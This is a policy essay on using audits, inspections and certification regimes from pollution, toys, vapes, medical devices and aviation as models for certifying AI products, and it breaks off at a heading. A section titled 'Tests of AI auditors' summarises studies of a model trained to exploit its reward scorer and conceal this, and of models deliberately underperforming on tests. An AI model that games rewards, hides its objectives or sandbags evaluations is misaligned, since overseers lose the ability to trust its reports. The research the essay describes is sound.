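Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the state regulator. The plant picks and pays the auditor, though the other rules look strict on paper. Audit teams need recertification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its licence.

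Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost about $800. Auditors could charge so little because many of them apparently skipped some of the measurements. Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They left 240 under the old system and randomly moved 233 to a new one, which ran for two years and made four changes:

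- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a common fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned about $1,050 per audit, and the worst quarter earned about $700.

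Under the old system, an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client and gained nothing. The new system stopped clients from dismissing the auditor or withholding the fee, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose money and future work. The changes depended on each other. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and still filed false reports if no one had repeated their readings, and plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor if assignment had not been random.

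Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants combined.

| | Over the limit, according to the auditor | Over the limit, according to the engineers | Just under the limit, according to the auditor | Just under the limit, according to the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
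| Old system | 16% | 44% | 37% | 10% |
| New system | 33% | 39% | 18% | 9% |

The readings clustered just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, which suggests that auditors under the old system invented numbers that would pass without looking too good.

Auditors under the old system reported about 35% of the violations that the engineers found, while those under the new system reported about 86%. In the deterrence condition, that increase would more than double p, the chance of detection, without any additional audits.

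In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. The reform therefore worked by changing incentives, not by recruiting more honest auditors. The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. However, reported pollution at these plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus was important.

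The plants also responded. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were severe, such as threatening closure or cutting off electricity. When a plant was above ten times the limit, more than 70% were severe. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to buy new equipment, even if its auditor was honest.

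The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. According to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

The same conflict of interest later arose with automatic emission monitors. Deka, a researcher at the same university, describes how plants in Surat chose and paid the monitors' vendors. The regulator found that the devices recorded incorrect measurements, and ordered independent calibration. Software that checks AI systems for compliance could have this problem too if developers choose and pay its vendor.

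This trial strongly supports the random assignment and common industry fund that Anthropic suggests for frontier evaluators. But it tested several measures together. A common fund might achieve very little if developers could still choose their evaluator and nobody repeated the tests.

### Random inspections and targeted ones

The same four economists also tested whether more frequent visits by the regulator's own inspectors could reduce pollution. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of a group of Gujarat plants, and compliance rose only slightly.

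The extra inspections went to the wrong plants because they were assigned at random. When officials chose for themselves, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the plants most likely to face a severe penalty. Duflo and colleagues used the trial's results to model the regulator's choices, and in their simulations, inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio depends on the model, but the experiment measured the weak effect of the random visits directly.

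*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) shows how much work one difficult plant can take. Officials inspected the plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close in January. After it installed new equipment, they inspected it twice more, ordered it to close again in May, and finally accepted a change to its production process in June. The case took four inspections and two closure orders over nine months. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend this kind of escalating enforcement.

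According to the supplement, the extra inspections did not drive plants out of business. About 12% of the plants with extra visits closed during the study, compared with about 14% of the others. The supplement also reports that letters the researchers sent to remind some plants of the pollution limits had no significant effect. Those plants already knew the limits, though, so reminders may still help AI developers who have never heard of the rules.

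### Safety inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from a list of eligible businesses, which created a natural experiment. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected businesses with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. According to Claims Journal (2012), the businesses each had a single location and were in industries with high injury rates, such as woodworking and metalworking, and the inspections took place between 1996 and 2006.

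Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or firm survival. Successful enforcement closed the tutoring firm in the worked example, but evidently did not usually close firms in California, perhaps because fitting a saw guard costs much less than €30,000 a year.

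Random inspections worked in California but did little in Gujarat. One likely reason is that California had already done the most important targeting by selecting only from dangerous industries. Also, the Californian researchers compared an inspection with no inspection, whereas most of the Indian plants were already getting some visits, and the extra ones often went to plants that officials had good reason to skip.

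The federal safety agency ran a similar but much larger lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a sample of 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The programme focused on workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. Each inspection cost about $3,400, or about $1,400 per serious injury prevented. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

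They could estimate this only because the agency had inspected some workplaces at random. If inspectors visit only firms they already suspect, nobody learns how many violations they miss elsewhere. A new AI regulator would know much less than Gujarat's officials, who had years of files on each plant. It would therefore be wise to spend much of its early budget on random checks, even though these catch fewer violators, and use the results to target later ones.

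### Fake products and the Energy Star label

Energy Star is a voluntary US label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers, and for most of them the maker only had to declare that the product qualified. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested whether anyone checked these declarations. It invented four companies, gave each a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone, and applied for labels for 20 nonexistent products.

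According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), 15 of the 20 products got the label, two did not, and three applications were still unanswered when the investigation ended. One product that got the label was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that an automated system handled such applications, and that probably nobody had read the description because the energy figures were plausible. An "air cleaner" also qualified, although the picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor got the label in 30 minutes.

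The investigators falsely claimed that their dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on the official list. This prompted a question, but an email confirming the figure was enough to settle it. Real companies that had seen two of the fake firms listed as Energy Star partners then tried to buy from them.

Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent organisation. The programme rejected two of them, a light bulb and a ventilating fan, because officials checked with the laboratory or trade association and found no record of the products. For the third, an air cleaner, officials asked whether it met the required safety standard and accepted another email as proof. The programme did not answer the application for the fourth, a string of lights. A rule requiring third-party certification therefore works only if someone contacts the third party. This takes a few minutes,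 and it was the only check in the test that stopped a fake product.

GAO did not measure how many real manufacturers lied or test the checks done after sale, which had caught some large companies. Competitors' complaints about LG's refrigerators, for example, led to an agreement with the Department of Energy on how to test them. But these checks were least likely to reach small makers, because rivals have little reason to buy and test a little-known company's product, and officials said they tested only "high-volume" products because of limited resources.

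The government had already begun planning stricter rules before GAO published its results. Wendt, in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, reports that the programme revised its certification process and enforcement after the embarrassment. From 2011, manufacturers needed a certificate from an independent, government-recognised body, based on tests in a recognised laboratory, and certifiers had to retest a share of the products each year. These rules would keep a product like the petrol-powered alarm clock from being certified. They also brought back part of the Gujarat problem, because manufacturers generally choose and pay their certifier. This makes the retests especially important.

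### The TRUSTe seal and adverse selection

A lax voluntary certificate can be worse than useless if bad firms want it more than good ones do, a problem economists call adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined this problem using TRUSTe, a company that sold websites a seal for following its privacy rules.

His test follows from Bayes' rule. Let s mean that a site has the seal and t that it is trustworthy. Seeing the seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

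P(s | t) > P(s | not t),

or in words, if trustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. In a made-up example, 900 of 1,000 homework tutors are safe and 100 are not. If 10% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones buy a seal, then 30 of the 120 tutors with seals are unsafe, or 25%. Among the tutors without seals, only 8% are unsafe, so a parent would do better to avoid the seal. This could easily happen, because a well-known firm has less need for a badge than one that parents have reason to doubt.

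Edelman judged whether sites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited hundreds of thousands of websites. The software gave each site a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs the site offered to scan them for spyware. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to fail these tests as sites without it. One site with the seal, which promised free gifts, led to 485 emails a week at a single address.

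Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years and had not required a single member to change anything in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman also argues that a certifier that earns a fee for each seal and nothing for a rejection is unlikely to write tough rules. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped promised annual reviews of certified companies in more than a thousand cases.

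The comparison is observational, so it is weaker evidence than the trials. Sites that collect a lot of personal data have more reason to buy a privacy seal and more opportunity to misuse the data. Edelman partly addressed this by comparing only "complex" commercial sites, and the difference remained. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly. It added that two of the four sites Edelman singled out were no longer in its programme and a third had appeared on its list by mistake. The objection about privacy is fair, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But visitors who saw the seal probably did not know how little those rules covered.

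Voluntary certification doesn't always turn out this way. Edelman found that a competing seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements and was a mildly good sign that a site was trustworthy. Under California's SB 813, a lenient certifier could have attracted the worst developers, because developers who most expect to be sued gain the most from legal protection.

### Tests of AI auditors

Honest auditors also need to be able to find the problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as an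 ordinary customer would, failed.

The experiment was very small, with only four teams and one model, and the fourth team may have been unlucky. Still, the result suggests that a certifier who sees only the finished product will miss some faults that the developer's records would reveal. A frontier laboratory can provide those records, but our tutoring firm has no training records for its base model because another company trained it.

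*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested a more direct form of cheating. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed worse than they could on certain tests. A second team could not reliably identify them. Further training on a single correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly accuse some developers.

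Both experiments tested the auditors' skill when they had good reason to look carefully. In Gujarat, auditors only had to measure smoke and wastewater, and the difficulty was getting them to report what they found. In an AI certification scheme, auditors could both miss problems and fail to report the ones they find.

### From factories to AI developers

The repeat readings in Gujarat worked because a limit of 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre means the same to everyone. If an auditor reported 140 and the engineers measured 400, there was reason to doubt the auditor's report. Two certifiers of an AI homework tutor might ask it different questions and honestly disagree about whether it is safe. Nobody could fairly pay them according to their accuracy unless they used the same questions and the same rules for marking the answers.

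With such a standard, repeating a test would be easier for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, but a certifier can save the exact version of the model it tested, and a second certifier can test it again for little money. Making sure that customers get the same version is harder. Plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters just for the visit, and GAO mentions earlier findings that appliance makers can use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. Similarly, a developer can change an app's standing instructions the day after it passes. A re-tester should therefore also use the product unannounced, as a customer would. This works for an app on the firm's own server, but it cannot reveal what other people have done to their copies of an open-weight model.

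A small inspectorate would achieve much more by repeating certifiers' tests than by visiting developers. Suppose 200 certifiers handle the 100,000 developers in the worked example, and the regulator uses its 2,000 yearly assessments to repeat ten tests per certifier. If a certifier falsely passes 29% of products, about the rate of false reports in Gujarat, ten random repeat tests have a 97% chance of finding at least one false pass. If the regulator used the same assessments to visit developers, each developer would have only a 2% chance of being checked that year. A certifier with hundreds of paying clients also has far more to lose than a three-person firm.

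Finding enough certifiers would be difficult. Gujarat's rules limit a four-person audit team to 15 plants a year. At that rate, 100,000 developers would need about 27,000 auditors.

The larger problem is that certifiers see only the developers who apply. Duflo and colleagues report that about 30% of the plants in their trial submitted no audit in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them and cut off their water and electricity. Some said the rule did not apply to them, and others took the risk. The reform made no clear difference to this share, and the researchers saw signs that some especially dirty plants stayed away. The regulator did not have a definitive list of the plants that needed an audit, even though a textile factory with a boiler and a chimney is much easier to find than a three-person AI developer.

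## How product-safety regimes deal directly with many small makers

Other regulators already deal with makers nearly as scattered as AI developers, such as vape shops that mix their own liquids, carpenters who sell wooden toys, and hobbyists who build aeroplanes in their garages. American and European rules for these makers range from examining every product to letting people build what they like but limiting how they use it.

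### E-cigarettes: approval for every product

In the United States, nobody may legally market a new tobacco product until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it. The applicant must show that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". For an e-cigarette, this means weighing the smokers who might switch to it against the teenagers who might take it up. *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), a decision of the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, recounts that the rule began to apply to e-cigarettes in 2016, when many were already on sale. The FDA delayed enforcing the rule against those products while their makers prepared applications, and the deadline eventually became September 2020.

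According to FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics*, makers had applied for about 26.6 million e-cigarette products by September 2025. One company accounted for more than 17 million of them, presumably by listing every combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size. FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, a report to Congress, explains that any change to a component or ingredient creates a new product, so the law encourages long lists. The table shows what had happened to the applications. The FDA says such figures are generally accurate to within 10%.

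| Outcome by September 2025 | E-cigarette products |
|---|---|
| Refused at the first check, for completeness | 19.8 million |
| Refused at the second check, for enough information to review | 5.2 million |
| Denied | 1.5 million |
| Withdrawn or closed | 83,000 |
| Still pending | 146,000 |
| Authorised | 39 |

More than 90% of the applications therefore failed before any scientist had to judge the product. The complete ones took much longer to process. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide, but Altria (2026), the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, says in a lawsuit that the agency has never met that deadline.

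NicQuid, which makes nicotine liquids, applied to the FDA in 2020. The FDA turned it down in May 2024, partly because the company had no randomised trial, long-term study or similarly strong evidence that its flavoured liquids did more than tobacco-flavoured ones to help smokers switch. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the FDA had applied this evidence requirement as a binding rule without first asking for public comment. It threw out the denials for NicQuid and several other vape companies, which left NicQuid without a final answer six years after it applied.

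Large companies have done better. When the FDA authorised JUUL's products in July 2025, JUUL described itself as the only authorised American vapour company that did not also make cigarettes, according to Dailyfly's *FDA Authorizes Marketing of Select JUUL Products Following Scientific Review*. The FDA authorised three more JUUL products on August 28, 2026, bringing the total to 48, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported. FDA's *CTP Newsroom* (2026) shows no further e-cigarette authorisations through October.

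Most US spending on e-cigarettes goes to products that are not on the list. *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) matched the authorised products to scanner data from convenience stores, supermarkets and similar shops. It found that unauthorised products made up 69.4% of e-cigarette sales by value, and 97.6% of sales of disposable devices. The estimate could be too high, because makers may relabel an authorised product without telling the public, or too low, because the data exclude vape shops and websites. British American Tobacco, which loses sales to these products, also puts the share at about 70%. The number of products on sale has not fallen. GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026) cites a count of more than 6,000 in June 2024, and *New E-cigarette Sales Data from CDC Foundation's Monitoring Tobacco Project*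 (Gromov, 2026) reports 6,957 in the six months to March 2026.

Enforcement has grown, but from almost nothing. In the 2025 fiscal year the FDA had about 19 full-time inspectors for tobacco manufacturers. They and their colleagues covered more than 1,100 makers, about 800 of them vape shops. The agency also inspected some 119,000 retailers but filed only about 20 penalty complaints against physical shops for selling unauthorised products, at a little over $21,000 each. That averages about $3.50 per inspected retailer. Even if only one in twenty sold unauthorised products, the expected penalty for those shops would be about $70. Seizures and warning letters add to this, but the total seems unlikely to outweigh the profit on a shelf of popular vapes.

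Two port operations that year seized 6.5 million devices worth well over $100 million. British American Tobacco values the unauthorised market at £7 billion a year, so these seizures removed little more than 1% of it. The GAO counted 88 Justice Department enforcement actions over four years, 50 of which consisted of putting a seller on a list of non-compliant delivery businesses.

The makers have also adapted. According to AsiaOne's *Authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes in the US* (2026), a Reuters report, seizures and tariffs reduced imports in early 2025, but imports then recovered. On October 30, 2026, officers raided a warehouse complex near Los Angeles and found about 850,000 vapes and components, and machinery for branding and packaging them. A person involved in the investigation called the discovery the first evidence that major Chinese brands had moved some production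 to the United States.

In May 2026 the agency partly gave up on enforcing approval before sale. FDA (2026) announced that it would not prioritise action against certain e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications had passed the early checks, unless the products had features such as cartoon characters or posed unusual dangers, and that it would publish a list of the products covered. According to Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026), the decision surprised senior officials in the agency's tobacco centre. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint* (2026) argues that the policy unlawfully lets potentially thousands of products stay on sale indefinitely. But makers that had expected neither approval nor punishment now have a reason to apply.

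The regime has had some effect. Vaping among young people has fallen since 2019, and the FDA notes that the decline coincided with more enforcement. Tobacco companies said in 2026 that stricter enforcement was affecting the illegal market. But enforcement was partial, and when the FDA concentrated on flavoured cartridges such as JUUL's, many young users switched to disposable devices in the same flavours.

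### CE marking: trust the maker and take samples

The European Union avoids a flood of applications by letting the makers of most toys, electrical goods and machinery assess their own products. The maker checks the product against the legal requirements, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. A notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated, has to examine only the riskier products, or those for which no suitable standard exists. For example, a toy that follows the official standards needs no outside check unless it has a hazard they don't cover.

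The European Union has more than two million manufacturing firms, most of them with fewer than ten employees. Many make goods that need no CE mark, and no central register shows which firms make goods that do. Small makers get no general exemption from the safety requirements, but by self-declaring they avoid the certifier's fee and the wait.

A declaration is worth little if the person signing it does not understand the rules. Narayanan and colleagues describe how the American workplace safety agency helps firms comply through an advice service and pauses enforcement while they do so. They recommend a similar pilot office for AI in the US Department of Commerce. Such an office would be a cheap addition to any scheme that relies on self-declaration.

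Official checks have found high failure rates. When the European Commission proposed stricter market surveillance in December 2017, it reported that 32% of inspected toys failed to meet the requirements for safety or consumer information. The figure was 40% for protective equipment, 47% for construction products and 58% for electronics.

Inspectors choose products they already suspect, as EU law requires, so the Commission's 32% failure rate for inspected toys does not mean that a third of the toys in European shops are dangerous. Suppose a market has 900 toys from careful makers, of which 5% break the rules, and 100 toys from dubious sellers, of which half do. The true rate is 9.5%, but if inspectors take 60% of their sample from the dubious sellers, 32% of the sample will fail, matching the Commission's figure. Better targeting would raise the failure rate further even if every toy stayed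 the same.

The percentages also count a missing address as a failure, just as they do a choking hazard. They are based on types of product, not units sold, so a bad toy that sells fifty copies counts as much as a good one that sells a million. The percentages can also understate failures, because inspectors may never come across goods posted by an unknown seller, and checking paperwork will not reveal a faulty circuit. Only a random sample, like the ones that workplace inspectors drew in the United States, could measure compliance in the whole market.

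The official figures show that many makers sign declarations that are untrue or that they do not understand. The figures cannot show whether third-party certification would have worked better, because the Commission did not compare similar products under the two systems. The EU has nevertheless chosen the same mark for high-risk AI systems.

### Children's products: an exemption for small batches

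In 2007 American companies recalled millions of toys, many because their paint contained lead. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that set strict limits on lead and required an independent laboratory to test products designed mainly for children 12 or younger. The maker or importer must then issue a certificate based on the results.

The law treated a multinational and a retired carpenter alike. A $1,000 test would add half a cent to the price of each doll in a run of 200,000 identical dolls, but $50 to the price of each wooden train if the carpenter made only twenty. Small toymakers campaigned against the rule, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission repeatedly postponed much of the testing. Congress amended the law in 2011.

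To qualify as a small-batch manufacturer, a business must have had no more than $1 million in revenue from all consumer products in the previous year, a limit that now rises with inflation, and made no more than 7,500 units of the product in question. It must also register with the Commission every year. A firm that makes 5,000 puzzles but takes in $20 million from other consumer products does not qualify, and neither does a tiny firm that makes 10,000 whistles.

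Registration exempts small-batch makers from outside testing for only some hazards. They may use other evidence to show that a toy meets the limits on lead in its materials and on certain plastic softeners, as well as most of the general toy standard. They must still pay for third-party tests for lead in paint, for small parts that could choke a young child, and for products such as cribs, dummies and baby walkers. They must also meet the same limits as every other maker, issue a certificate and, where practicable, mark the product so that buyers can trace it.

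Two other concessions help small makers without exempting them. The Commission lets a toymaker rely on a supplier's test, so a paint company can have its red paint tested once for hundreds of customers. It has also ruled that some materials, such as untreated wood, do not need lead tests.

Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 34 in 2011, and those for lead fell from 19 to 4. It is hard to credit third-party testing with the whole decline, because although tests for lead paint and small parts had started by then, much of the other testing became compulsory only at the end of 2011. The new lead limits and the bad publicity of 2007 probably mattered too, and the number of recalls also depends on how hard officials look for unsafe toys. There appears to be no published comparison of injuries from small-batch products and fully tested ones, so nobody can say with confidence whether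 the exemption is safe. The argument for it is that a maker of a few thousand toys can harm only a limited number of children.

### Medical devices: too few certifiers

Europe's rules for medical devices show what happens when a government demands more certification than certifiers can supply. A French company, PIP, filled breast implants with industrial silicone although a notified body had certified its quality system. The scandal led the EU to adopt a stricter regulation in 2017, which required more clinical evidence, ended self-declaration for some products, including much medical software, and made every notified body reapply for permission to work.

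Roughly 35,000 companies make medical technology in Europe, and more than nine in ten are small or medium-sized. When the new rules began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about twenty notified bodies had permission to certify devices under them. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. More than 20,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and getting a new one typically took 13 to 18 months.

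The regulation gave small manufacturers no general exemption, and notified bodies that had enough work could turn clients away. A company with one product for a rare disease was an unattractive client, because assessing its device took much of the work needed for a best-selling one and was unlikely to lead to much repeat business. In surveys by industry associations, many manufacturers said they planned to drop products instead of certifying them again. The associations wanted the deadlines moved, so these answers deserve some caution. But hospital doctors also reported shortages as the regulation began to reduce the supply of useful devices, including specialised catheters for newborn babies with heart defects.

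In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To benefit, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024, and its device had to pose no unacceptable risk. The application requirement was sensible because it kept firms moving towards certification. Still, the stricter rules will have taken eleven years from adoption to apply in full, and firms that had paid for early certification had to compete for several more years with firms that had not. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regime, partly by ending the fixed five-year life of certificates.

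Diagnostic tests faced an even larger change, with the share that needed a notified body set to rise from about 8% to about 80%. The EU postponed those deadlines too. A government can expand a certification requirement quickly, but training someone to judge clinical evidence takes years, and a new certifier then needs official designation before starting work.

The regulation has one useful exception. A hospital may make a device for its own patients without a CE mark if no suitable product is on the market and the hospital does not pass the device on to anyone else. It must document the device and meet the basic safety requirements, but it doesn't have to wait for certification.

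### Amateur-built aircraft: limits on use

Aviation law goes furthest in regulating use instead of manufacture. An American company that wants to sell finished airliners or ordinary light aircraft needs a type certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues after examining the design, the calculations and the test flights. The company also needs approval for its production system, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The process can take years and cost many millions of dollars, which a few dozen established manufacturers can afford.

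Someone who builds an aeroplane in a garage does not need a type certificate. The aircraft qualifies as amateur-built if amateurs did most of the construction for their own education or recreation, a requirement pilots call the "51% rule". The builder may buy a kit, but may not simply pay a company to assemble it. An inspector examines the finished aircraft and the builder's records, but does not certify that the design meets the standards for factory-built aircraft.

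The FAA then restricts what the owner may do. During a test period, usually 25 or 40 flying hours, the aircraft must stay in an assigned area away from crowded places and may not carry passengers. Afterwards the owner can fly more freely and take friends along, but can never carry people or cargo for payment. A notice in the cabin warns passengers that the aircraft does not meet the standards for ordinary aircraft.

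About 33,000 amateur-built aircraft were on the American register when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, studied them in 2012. They made up nearly 10% of the general aviation fleet, which excludes airlines and the military, but had about 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. On these figures, an amateur-built aircraft was about 2.4 times as likely as another general aviation aircraft to have a fatal accident that year. The gap per hour of flight was probably wider, because amateur-built aircraft tend to fly less.

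The missing certificate does not explain the whole gap. The NTSB found that engine failures and loss of control were common causes, while structural failures were rare. Many accidents happened early in an aircraft's life or soon after a sale, and more than half of the 2011 accidents involved aircraft bought second-hand. The new owners had not learned how the aircraft behaved by building it or by flying it during its original test period. The NTSB therefore recommended better flight testing and pilot training, and did not propose abolishing the category.

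The United States accepts this higher risk because it falls mostly on people who chose it. The builder usually flies the aircraft, the passengers have read the warning, and the test area protects people on the ground.

### What changes when copies cost nothing

Parts of the aviation model would transfer well to AI. A hobbyist could run an uncertified homework tutor for her own children. The three-person firm could first test its tutor with fifty families who know that it is experimental and report what goes wrong. Since the app runs on the firm's server, the firm can limit the number of accounts, and an official can check that it has.

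But the firm wants to sell its tutor, and an amateur aircraft builder may not carry paying passengers. A close copy of the aviation rule would therefore exempt students and hobbyists from certification but not small businesses. A pilot who builds a bad wing is also likely to be in the plane when it fails, whereas a tutor that gives dangerous advice could harm the child using it rather than its developer.

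The greatest difficulty in applying this approach to AI models is that they are easy to copy. A garage-built aircraft takes hundreds or thousands of hours to make, carries a registration number and can be in only one place. Even with published plans, another builder still has to cut the metal and pass an inspection. But once a hobbyist publishes a model's weights, thousands of strangers can have a working copy the same afternoon, with no equivalent of the notice in an aircraft's cabin, and limits on use restrain only the people who choose to follow them.

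The small-batch exemption has a related weakness. Its ceiling of 7,500 units works because each additional toy takes materials and time to make. An AI rule could count users instead, and let the tutor launch on a self-declaration until it has 7,500 pupils. But the toy rule is based on the previous year's output, so under a similar AI rule, an app with 200 users in December could have two million by March and remain exempt until the following January. The threshold would have to apply as soon as the app crossed it, and the developer would have to stop taking new users until the certificate arrived. For a free open-weight model, a cap on revenue or official downloads would not reliably limit the harm.

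Other parts of the American toy law look more promising. The law still requires outside tests for the worst hazards even when the maker is tiny, and a rule for AI tutors could do the same. For example, the firm might itself declare that its app is accurate in mathematics but pay a laboratory to test how the app responds to a suicidal child. For some hazards, the firm could also rely on tests of its base model, much as a carpenter who makes toy trains relies on the paint company's test. But fine-tuning changes a model, whereas paint stays the same when it is brushed onto a train, so somebody would still need to repeat the most important tests on the finished app.

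Long waits for certification are a bigger problem for AI than for medical devices. A heart catheter may stay on the market for a decade, so an 18-month wait is a nuisance for the manufacturer. A developer who releases four versions a year would have replaced the product six times before the certificate arrived. The EU let uncertified devices stay on sale in the meantime, but that is easier to defend when doctors have used a product for years and know its faults, and most new AI apps have no such record. A government that wants third-party certification for AI should therefore build up the certifiers first and add product categories only as capacity allows.

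Regulators would also have to decide when two AI products are the same. American tobacco law treats nearly every change to a product as a new product, and one company listed 17 million products. An AI developer could generate that many variants of an app, and the paperwork for them, much faster. The FDA is now working on faster review for certain modifications, such as improved electronics (Koplow, 2026, *CTP Acting Director Statement*). An AI regulator would need something similar from the start, perhaps by approving a family of versions and specifying which changes require a new test.

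Of these methods, sampling may transfer best to apps that run on a developer's own server. Testing a toaster means buying it, shipping it to a laboratory and possibly destroying it. Automated tests of an app could be cheap enough for a regulator to add a random sample to its targeted checks and so learn the true failure rate, which Europe's product inspectors don't know. If a tutoring app fails, an order to switch it off takes effect for every user at once, unlike a toy recall.

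Sampling open-weight models after release finds faults only once people have made copies, so the regulator must rely on approval before release, which depends on developers applying. Most Chinese vape makers did not apply, even though they had to get a physical product through customs.

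## Product regimes that reach small makers through intermediaries

Vape makers could ignore the FDA because the shops that stocked their products had little to fear. Some other regimes put pressure on an intermediary that many producers must go through, such as an insurer, a bank or a large retailer. Kraakman calls these intermediaries gatekeepers. A rule aimed at them can work even if nobody has a list of the makers. It works better when the intermediary checks carefully and makers have no other way to reach customers.

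### Underwriters Laboratories: a private mark that makers need

Fire insurers in Chicago hired an electrical engineer, William Merrill, to look into the wiring at the World's Fair of 1893. The next year he used their money to open a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL writes safety standards, tests samples against them, and lets makers put its mark on products that pass.

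No general federal law requires a toaster to carry a safety mark like UL's, but a maker needs one to sell toasters in American shops. Large retailers ask for it because they fear lawsuits. Most states and cities have adopted the National Electrical Code, which requires a local inspector to approve the equipment installed in a building. Inspectors usually look for a recognised laboratory's mark. Federal workplace rules also require certification for many kinds of equipment. The workplace safety agency accepts certificates from about twenty laboratories, so UL has competitors.

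UL's inspectors visit factories unannounced, typically about four times a year, to check that the maker still builds what the laboratory tested. A maker who fails can lose the UL mark, and with it the retailers who would sell its product. UL doesn't have to search for makers who never apply, because retailers' buyers can easily see that a product lacks the mark and refuse to stock it.

Hoverboards were a hard test of this system. In 2015 many factories in southern China made nearly identical boards, and some of the batteries caught fire. Amazon stopped selling many models that December. UL published a standard for the boards' electrical systems early in 2016, and in February the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned importers and retailers that it would treat boards that failed the standard as hazardous. By July, ten companies had recalled about 500,000 boards. The recalls came within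 eight months of Amazon's decision, while the FDA took nearly four years to turn down NicQuid's application.

The simplest way to cheat is to print the mark without permission. When UL tested 400 counterfeit iPhone chargers in 2016, all but three failed a basic insulation test. UL now uses holograms on some labels and keeps a public database of certified products. An AI certificate would need a similar database from the start, since an image of a badge is even easier to copy than a label.

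A certification mark also doesn't make the products people already own any safer. New York City has required e-bikes sold there to be certified to UL standards since September 2023. Lithium-ion battery fires in the city rose from 268 in 2023 to 277 in 2024, though deaths fell from 18 to six. The city was also teaching people to charge their bikes safely, so the fall in deaths can't all be attributed to certification.

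### Payment cards: banks hold shops to a standard

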